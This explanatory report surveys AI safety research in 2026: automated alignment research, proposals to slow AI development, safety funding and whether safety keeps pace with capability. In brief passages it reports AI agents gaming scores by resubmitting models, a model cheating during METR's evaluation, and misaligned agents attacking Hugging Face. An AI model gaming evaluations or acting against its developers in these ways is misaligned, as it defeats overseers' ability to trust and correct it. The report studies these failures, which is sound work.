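*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested part of this plan. The researchers had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small open models, one at a time. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, and making claims a source doesn't support.

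Four AI agents first surveyed the existing research on a fault. Five others then worked on it in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method and wrote a short paper on it before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. The agent then trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, and a separate program scored the result. All five agents could see the scores and build on one another's methods.

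Chen and colleagues scored each method by the share of the possible improvement it achieved. A method that raises a model's result on a test from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to a perfect result. They combined several tests with a geometric mean, so closing 40% of the gap on one test and 10% on another counts as 20% (√(0.4 × 0.1)). A method that achieved no improvement on one of the tests scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

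For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large and mostly persisted when another AI system questioned the models in open-ended conversations.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea of their own. The researchers covered seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers received $150.

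This comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had one attempt and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods, and the top score among that many is usually partly luck. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general ability, so the agents only had to score above zero. The result is still useful because it shows that AI can cheaply try far more ideas than people can.

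A smaller test more closely resembled the long-term plan. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its safety training. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the test provides little evidence about whether an AI system could make a much more capable one safe.

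Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, object that there is no ready-made score for the most important safety questions. A realistic test could itself be dangerous, so researchers have to interpret indirect evidence. Human judgement on such questions is often wrong in consistent ways, and AI systems trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice. This can happen even if the systems aren't trying to deceive anyone.

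Even correct results can lead to a wrong conclusion when combined. Suppose three safety tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If they fail independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1%. If they share a mistaken assumption and always fail together, the chance is 10%. Research by copies of one AI system is especially likely to have shared weaknesses, because the copies have the same training. Physicists eventually abandoned their belief in the aether, a substance that light supposedly travelled through, after experiments contradicted it, but safety researchers may not be able to correct a mistake that leads to the release of a dangerous system.

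Chen and colleagues largely accept this objection and limit what they automate in response. They chose faults with public tests so that the result wouldn't depend on anyone's opinion, and they suggest that people design the tests while AI searches for methods that pass them. This division of labour is sensible, but it covers only faults that someone already knows how to measure. They also found cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, mostly agents resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

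Bowkis and colleagues see two possible ways forward. Developers could train AI systems on research that people can check and hope that good habits carry over to research they can't, or they could break hard questions into parts small enough to check. Neither approach yet deals with pieces of evidence that share the same hidden flaws, so the strategy works best for the easier parts of safety research. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability for a similar reason, because it is easier to find out whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become better aligned.

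### Slow capabilities down

The best-known recent proposal to slow down comes from the head of a company that builds frontier models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

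1. Every frontier developer gives independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

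Amodei wants companies to keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. He believes a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to learn from, and compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong.

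*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) makes a more formal argument for going slowly. People learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, but they can't undo what they have developed. Holding back now keeps open the option of stopping later if the technology turns out to be too dangerous. The paper shows that a limit which regulators adjust as they learn works well across a range of assumptions about what the company developing the technology wants and how it learns. Regulators would still need authority over everyone capable of developing the technology.

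Amodei made his proposal more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026), which sets out principles for legislation, including a limit on how fast AI can build AI. According to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*, he has in mind a period of 60 to 90 days in which an advanced model could not work on improving its own abilities. The delay would give people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one.

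The pauses companies have made are much shorter than a year or two. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks in the summer of 2026 and held back its largest planned training run while it put new safeguards in place, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that no incident prompted the delay and that he would extend it if necessary. Anthropic has also moved staff to safety work and plans to move another 100.

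Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help with capabilities research, and that six researchers from METR have had employee-like access since mid-October. It also reports that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after Amodei called for a slowdown.

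An obvious objection to slowing down is that rivals won't wait. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped alone for a year could therefore lose its lead. Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

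Amodei replies that everyone should slow down together, and that outside evaluators would let companies verify that the others are doing so. Binding rules would remove much of the disadvantage of being careful, at least within one country. Such rules may now be more likely in the United States because Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), although Trump can still veto them.

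The reply is weaker between countries. Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. A bigger lead would give American companies more room to slow down, but restrictions meant to preserve that lead also make it harder to persuade China to cooperate.

Companies could also appear to slow down without doing so. Elon Musk supported Amodei's proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding them would help against misuse by customers but do little about Amodei's first concern, since a model can help build its successor without leaving the company. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*,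 adds that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence to set a good example from the front, and that this encourages others to race.

### A toy model of the race

A simple calculation shows what slowing down could achieve. Suppose AI can now do tasks that would take a skilled person one working day, and people can reliably check tasks of the same length. Suppose also that the length of task AI can do doubles every 4 months, while the length people can reliably check doubles every 6 months. Both rates are illustrative assumptions.

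| Months from now | AI can do | People can reliably check | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 day | 1 day | 1 |
| 12 | 8 days | 4 days | 2 |
| 24 | 64 days | 16 days | 4 |
| 36 | 512 days | 64 days | 8 |

After *t* months, the ratio is 2^(*t*/4) ÷ 2^(*t*/6) = 2^(*t*/12), so it doubles every 12 months. If developers slow down so that AI's task length also doubles every 6 months, the ratio stays constant. It would also stay constant if checking sped up to double every 4 months, which more safety research and automated researchers are meant to achieve. A safety framework would instead stop AI progress whenever the ratio got too high.

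In this model, a single pause doesn't achieve much. If AI progress stops for six weeks while checking continues to improve, the ratio falls slightly, but it returns to its earlier level three months after progress resumes. It then continues to double every 12 months.

Regular waits would have a larger effect. Waiting two months after every four months of progress would stretch the doubling time from 4 months to 6, enough to hold the ratio constant. Amodei's 60 days would be about long enough if each new generation of AI took four months of work. With Anthropic's 14 days, the ratio would still double about every 18 months. These results are too favourable because they assume that all progress stops during the wait. Under Amodei's proposal, only the newest models would stop working on their successors, while people and older models could continue.

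The model assumes smooth progress. If a new method quadrupled AI's task length, AI would gain eight months of progress at once, and checking would need a year to catch up with that jump alone. A speed limit based on the average rate would give no warning of the jump.

It also treats the two rates as independent, although safety researchers learn from capable models and use them in their work. Slowing capabilities could therefore slow safety research as well, which is why Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have come too early. The length of a task is also a poor guide to its danger, because an AI system might do serious harm with a task that takes a person ten minutes.

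A growing ratio doesn't by itself prove that people are in more danger. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, and that a developer can hold a system back until better controls are ready. A company that gives AI only work the company can check is exposed to only part of the gap. But it gives up a growing share of what its systems could do, and its competitors may not be as willing to wait.

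The model's most important omission is that some safety problems may not yield to more time or effort. It assumes that checking always improves. If nobody finds a way to judge the kind of research that Bowkis and colleagues worry about, the length of such work that people can reliably check will not increase. Slowing AI from a 4-month to a 6-month doubling time would then only delay the problem, and the ratio would stay constant only if AI stopped getting better at that work.

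## Who pays for safety research, and how much?

Philanthropists, governments and AI companies all pay for safety research. Outside the companies, new commitments for 2026 total roughly $1 billion to $2 billion, at least half of it from a single philanthropic organisation. The companies may spend more on safety than everyone else combined, but they mostly don't publish how much.

### The largest funder

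Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety, security and training people for the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). By September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion for the year, having committed $352 million in August alone. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

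Funders often promise money over several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their developers, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

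Outsiders can check only part of the $1 billion. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from the online funding platform Manifund, tracks what funders publish. On 1 November, Coefficient's public lists for its two most relevant funds showed about $287 million in grants for 2026, but did not include the Resolution and Redwood grants. The lists are probably just out of date, since Coefficient keeps adding back-dated grants.

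Coefficient's staff find most projects themselves instead of waiting for applications. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the employee who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got $10 million 12 days after his first conversation with Coefficient, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. The organisation argues that money is worth more now than in two years, because groups need time to hire and plan. That argument is reasonable if very capable AI is close, but the process lets a few people make very large decisions quickly.

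### Smaller philanthropies

The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2025 it recommended about $34 million in grants. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* estimates that 86% of the money went to AI, based on the recipients' websites. In its main round for 2026, the fund recommended $63 million, with $34 million from Tallinn and $29 million from Moskovitz.

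Twelve part-time recommenders judged the applications in that round, in three tracks with different priorities. The fund had expected to give $2–4 million through its "Freedom" track but recommended $31 million. The head of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some applications its evaluators favoured did not go ahead. Separately, around 40 people can each approve faster grants from a personal budget of $400,000 to $500,000.

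Lightcone Commons, which started in July 2026, uses a similar process and expects to distribute about $45 million in its first round. Tallinn and Moskovitz are again among the funders. The 15 evaluators help decide who gets funded, and they include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander, some of the best-known participants in the debate about AI risk.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to support individuals and small projects, usually with grants of $10,000 to $150,000. It gave around $5–6 million a year through 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. EA Funds, which ran it, has replaced it with the Transformative AI Fund and hired a full-time head. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, now makes many of the smallest grants. It had made 1,276 by November, averaging about $7,200. Its fastest decisions take about five days or less.

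The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the 2023 pause letter, published eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.1 million. The largest was $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and $1 million went to the media company HITRECORD. The institute has paused its fellowships for doctoral students, and its only open programme pays people who make online content about AI safety. Much of its money therefore goes to persuading the public rather than to research.

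Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mainly funds academics. It gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. In 2026 it invited proposals on trustworthy AI, on understanding what happens inside models, and on the safety of many AI agents working together. It also funds work that advances AI capabilities.

### Governments

Governments have usually set up their own institutes or programmes. The UK government gave the predecessor of its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. In 2024 ARIA, the UK's agency for high-risk research, announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees that AI systems will stay within set limits. The same year, Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for a safety institute. These budgets cover several years and may have changed since.

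The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million for outside researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business contributed to it, as did Schmidt Sciences and other philanthropies. Nobody has published how much each gave, so it is unclear how much of the fund is public money.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA run AI Forge, which funds universities to study how to understand and control AI systems. Each current award is worth about $1.5 million over one year. That is a lot for a university group, but Coefficient's grant to Resolution is more than 100 times as large.

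### AI companies

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded, set up an AI Safety Fund of just over $10 million in October 2023. It had given out most of the money by the end of 2025 and now seems to be winding the fund down. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, which works out to about $10 million every five hours.

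The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could become a much bigger source of funding. In June 2026 it said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. The programme covers the safety of AI models, but also defences against pandemics and cyberattacks and the effects of AI on young people. It is therefore unclear how much of the money will go to safety research.

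Nvidia has committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. This is the largest corporate promise to outside researchers that Manifund lists, but Nvidia also sells most of the chips for training AI.

Companies probably spend more on their own safety teams than any of these programmes spends. Anthropic plans to move another 100 employees to safety work. If each of them costs $1 million a year in pay and computing (an invented but plausible figure), the move would cost $100 million a year, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026.

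Even a company that wanted to publish its safety spending would have trouble defining it, because some work makes models both safer and more useful. A company that counts all such work as safety research could report a safety budget many times larger than a company that counts only work with no commercial use.

### Adding it up

The table separates grants for 2025 from newer figures, many of which are plans or pledges. Coefficient's figure comes from its own post, and most of the others come from Manifund, which calls many of its numbers best guesses.

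| Funder | Grants or commitments in 2025 | Newer figure | What the newer figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Commitments expected in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | Over $130 million | Grants in preparation in June 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Target for 2026, since removed from its website |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | Up to $100 million | Plan for 2026, for all its causes |
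| Astralis Foundation | Not published | About $100 million | Target for 2026 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million | Grants recommended in its 2026 main round |
| Lightcone Commons | Did not exist | About $45 million | Expected total of its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $15 million | $40 million | Estimate for 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Estimate for 2026 |
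| Future of Life Institute | $7 million | Not published | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1.2 million | $4 million | Estimate for 2026 |
| Alignment Project | – | Over £27 million | Pooled fund, not an annual sum |
| Nvidia | – | $250 million | Pledge of computing power over five years |

Manifund's estimates for all the philanthropic funders it profiles add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.9 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is probably too high, because it includes some money twice and funders may miss their targets. If Coefficient is the only funder that gives as much as it expects to, the total is about $1 billion. Government and company programmes for outside researchers add some money to either total, so $1–2 billion is a fair range for new commitments in 2026.

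Only part of that money will pay for research in 2026. If Coefficient's grants last two years on average, as Redwood's does, $1 billion of commitments pays for about $500 million of work a year. The totals also include career grants, policy work and campaigning, but they leave out what developers spend on their own teams.

### Compared with spending on AI

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. Safety commitments of $1–2 billion equal 0.14–0.28% of that. This expenditure mostly pays for data centres and chips, which the companies will use for years, largely to serve customers. Safety researchers use some of them too. The percentage therefore doesn't compare spending on safety with spending on research to make AI more powerful.

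Research budgets are a better comparison. R&D World reports that Anthropic spent $9.74 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. At that rate it would spend about $19.5 billion over the full year, so the commitments from outside funders equal 5–10% of one developer's research budget. But Anthropic's figure includes its own safety research, so it doesn't measure capabilities research alone.

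Safety's share of research spending across the whole field depends mainly on how much of their own budgets developers devote to it. Suppose all frontier developers together spend $100 billion a year on research, and outside funders add $1.5 billion for safety. If developers devote 2% of their research budgets to safety, the total for safety is $3.5 billion out of $101.5 billion, or 3.4%. If they devote 10%, the share is 11.3%. Doubling outside funding would add less than one and a half percentage points in either case. So although Coefficient's growth has transformed the budgets of independent groups, it can't make up for developers that spend little on safety.

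### A third of the research budget

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Most respondents to AI Impacts' survey also wanted more safety research, but this proposal is much more specific.

A developer that spends a third of its AI research budget on safety spends 50 cents on it for every dollar that goes to other AI research. To meet that target, Anthropic would have had to spend about $3.2 billion on safety in the first half of 2026. That is more than all outside funders are likely to commit in the whole year, so one large developer that met the target would change the field's finances more than any philanthropist has.

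The field might struggle to use so much money well. Coefficient Giving reports more promising projects than people to work on them, and says a shortage of staff is the main limit on its own grants. In February 2026, leaders in the field broadly agreed that they were short of talent rather than money. Beginners may still find funding hard to get. A $1 million round on the website grantmaking.ai funded only 33 of 581 applications, though the organisers had screened out 143 of them.

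The share of a developer's budget that goes to safety can also be a misleading measure of effort. Training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, while a team that looks for flaws in an existing model may need much less, so a developer could assign a third of its researchers to safety and still spend far less than a third of its budget on it. A developer could also reach a third on paper by relabelling ordinary product work as safety research.

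The strongest argument for a fixed share for safety is that it grows with the danger. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure nearly quadrupled in a year, from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025. At that pace, a fixed sum for safety would quickly become trivial. But the rule would need an outside body to decide what counts as safety research, and no developer has accepted one.

### Does the money shape the consensus?

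Coefficient accounts for about 70% of the 2025 grants in Manifund's estimates, and would account for just over half of the 2026 total if every funder met its target. Moskovitz also pays for much of the latest round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Because the field depends on so few donors, researchers have a reason not to annoy them.

Shared funding could explain researchers' agreement better than knowledge does, as in Boaz Miller's example of the tobacco-funded studies. Suppose ten groups with different views apply for money, and a funder picks the three that share its concerns. All ten state their views honestly, but the three funded groups publish more and appear at more conferences. After a few years the field looks more worried, although nobody has changed their mind.

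The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* accuses people linked to effective altruism of orchestrating public support for a slowdown. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The article traces grants and past jobs that connect the funders to the two non-profits that helped organise "Pacing the Frontier", the July letter from AI company employees. One of the non-profits, Encode AI, has received money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute.

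These connections should be public, but they don't show that anyone coordinated the signatories or that the warnings are false. The article also says the letter called for slowing AI development, but the signatories asked for tools that would make a later slowdown possible. The attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of what safety funders believe. Redwood, which relies heavily on Coefficient, helped investigate it, but OpenAI also reported that its own agents were responsible, even though it had every reason to play the attack down.

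According to The Stanford Review, Coefficient provides most of the funding for the Forecasting Research Institute, whose surveys are among the best evidence on expert opinion. If that's right, the Institute has still published results its main funder might not like, such as superforecasters' very low estimates of the chance of extinction. A funder is more likely to influence which questions surveyors ask. For example, surveys about the chance of extinction are much easier to find than surveys about what would make researchers stop worrying.

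Katja Grace of AI Impacts has answered the suspicion that her survey is designed to please funders. She writes that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. She adds that the team spends about $100,000 paying respondents to reduce non-response bias, which would be strange if it wanted biased results. She doesn't name the funders in her reply.

This answers the charge of cheating well, but it is a weaker answer to the worry about selection, since easy funding may mean that donors already like what the survey measures. Still, funding doesn't easily explain the survey's results, because most respondents are ordinary machine-learning researchers whose salaries don't depend on safety donors. Money from safety funders may have strongly influenced what specialists study and how loudly they speak, but it can't have persuaded thousands of conference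 authors who take no part in the work it funds.

### Money on the other side

Companies that sell AI have an interest in fewer restrictions, and their leaders have spent heavily to get them. According to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026), OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, and its two founders gave another $50 million.

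The group is trying to influence at least 48 races for the US Congress. These donors gave it $75 million, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026, though the money pays for election campaigns and not research. OpenAI says the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity.

AI companies don't all push for the same policies. The Stanford Review reports that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, an advocacy group that provides most of the money for Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee. Anyone who discounts warnings because safety donors paid for them should also discount reassurance from people who profit from selling AI. The incentive to reassure is probably stronger, since the companies' revenue is many times the safety field's budget.

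### Fortunes made from AI

Safety donors and AI companies are becoming harder to tell apart. In September, Stan (2026) warned in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of safety funding depended on Anthropic and OpenAI listing their shares. Anthropic began trading in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but OpenAI has postponed its listing until next year.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that Anthropic recorded about $2 billion in charges for matching donations in the third quarter. These sums are for all charitable causes, including global health and animal welfare.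 But if 1% of the co-founders' pledge went to AI safety, that amount would be about as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

That money may take years to arrive, and it could shrink before it does. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading developers are to lose 80% of their value within two years. He suspects that the wealth of Tallinn and Moskovitz also depends heavily on AI, so a crash could hit most safety funders at once. One commenter replied that this might be fine, because safety funding would be less urgent if AI stalled. That seems right for research on future systems, but organisations that had hired people because of multi-year funding promises would still have to lay them off.

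Safety funders with large holdings in AI companies also have a reason to avoid funding work that would lower the value of their shares, such as campaigns for strict limits on training. Some funders try to prevent this conflict of interest. The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient invests in an AI or biosecurity company, it now gives its stake to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it supports.

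Tallinn's priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, which suggests that such a conflict doesn't always decide what a donor supports. The risk is greatest for independent evaluators, who check the companies' work. If Anthropic's shareholders become their main donors, they will depend on people who lose money whenever the evaluators find a serious fault in Anthropic's models.

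## Is safety research keeping pace?

Safety research is probably not keeping pace, as far as anyone can measure. Conferences accept many times more safety papers than in 2019, and some new AI models misbehave less often than their predecessors in their developers' tests. But AI systems have improved very quickly at long, independent tasks, and checking what they are doing has in some ways become harder. Researchers interviewed for NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) also think safety is falling behind.

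Effort and results in safety research need separate measures, because a field can double in size without making anything safer, and a small team might solve a problem that a thousand people had failed to solve. Neither has an agreed unit. Effort could be measured in people, papers, money or computing power, but each of these requires deciding which work counts as safety research.

Results are even harder to measure. One clear success in a capability test is enough to show that a system can do something, but no number of good results in a safety test can fully rule out that it will ever do something harmful. If a model causes a disaster once in a million tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the problem 99% of the time.

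### Papers

Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety and related topics, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, gives a higher share. It used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, based on their titles and abstracts. It counted work on misalignment and the dangers of frontier AI as safety research, but not work on fairness, truthfulness or ordinary reliability. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, although the 2026 figure doesn't include NeurIPS yet.

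The two estimates don't form a trend, because the Observatory looked at AI papers in general and the newer count covers only three selective conferences. But within the newer count, the share of safety papers rose a lot. The conferences accepted more than 300 other papers for every safety paper in 2019, and about 11 for every safety paper in 2026.

Some of the growth may come from machine-learning researchers now describing their usual work as safety research. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The lower share could also mean that ordinary machine-learning researchers have taken up the subject, which would be good news. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts can't reliably distinguish between these explanations.

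The papers are also spread unevenly across topics. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Only 34 are about scheming and deception, and nine are about *control*, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users. The count excludes preprints, reports and blog posts, where a lot of safety research appears.

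A count of papers also leaves out research that companies don't publish. If frontier developers publish their safety research but keep their best capabilities research secret, safety's share of papers will be higher than its share of all research.

### People

Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked on technical AI safety, and another 500 on subjects such as policy and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. He listed the organisations in the field and estimated the size of each from its staff page, LinkedIn and published work. For technical safety, he looked for teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability.

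McAleese counted only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, which surprised some readers. One noticed that he had revised his figures for earlier years upwards and suggested that the new total might be 50–100% too low. The count also predates Anthropic's recent transfers of staff to safety work. *Safety Research & Resources* cites a looser estimate from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand" people work on major AI risks, including staff of large companies and universities.

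McAleese found that the number of technical safety staff grew by about 21% a year. One reader put the growth of capabilities research at 30–40%. At 35%, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would fall by about 10% a year (1.21 ÷ 1.35 = 0.90). Safety research therefore seems to be falling behind if measured by headcount, but catching up if measured by papers. Both could be right if many of the new authors work on safety only part of the time, or in university groups that McAleese didn't list.

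### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years, a commitment that would have been easy to measure.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the share of its computing power set aside would have shrunk, because the promise didn't cover computing power secured later. If OpenAI's total computing power had tripled every year, what was a fifth of it in July 2023 would have been less than 1% by July 2026.

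After Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team never got close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check. Spending is also hard to compare because developers mostly don't publish their safety budgets.

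### How fast capabilities have grown

The best-known measure of AI's progress on long tasks is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to how the models' success rate falls as tasks get longer.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
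| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated that AI models' time horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. On an earlier version of the measure, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. That means it doubled at least every four and a half months.

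These figures have limits. A system that fails half the time still needs supervision, and success on software tasks may not carry over to other work. METR has too few long tasks to measure horizons above 16 hours reliably. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. GPT-5.6 Sol badly compromised METR's investigation of it by cheating, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. But the trend is much larger than these errors. The horizon grew about 200-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, and would still have grown more than 160-fold if the later figure were 20% too high.

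### Safety tests that mostly measure capability

Safety has no equivalent of the time horizon. Researchers have written many safety tests, but a better score on one of them doesn't necessarily mean that safety research has achieved anything. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far such scores simply follow a model's general ability. The main part of their study worked like this:

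1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. They used a method called principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination explained 71% of the variation between models, so they used it as each model's capability score.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no consistent relationship, and −100% means the reverse order.

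In the table, a higher score on a test always means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tend to do worse.

| Safety test | What it covers | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowing everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising superhuman AI | 78% |
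| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating what the user believes | −67% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the safety tests correlated closely with capability. For comparison, students' scores on the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82.

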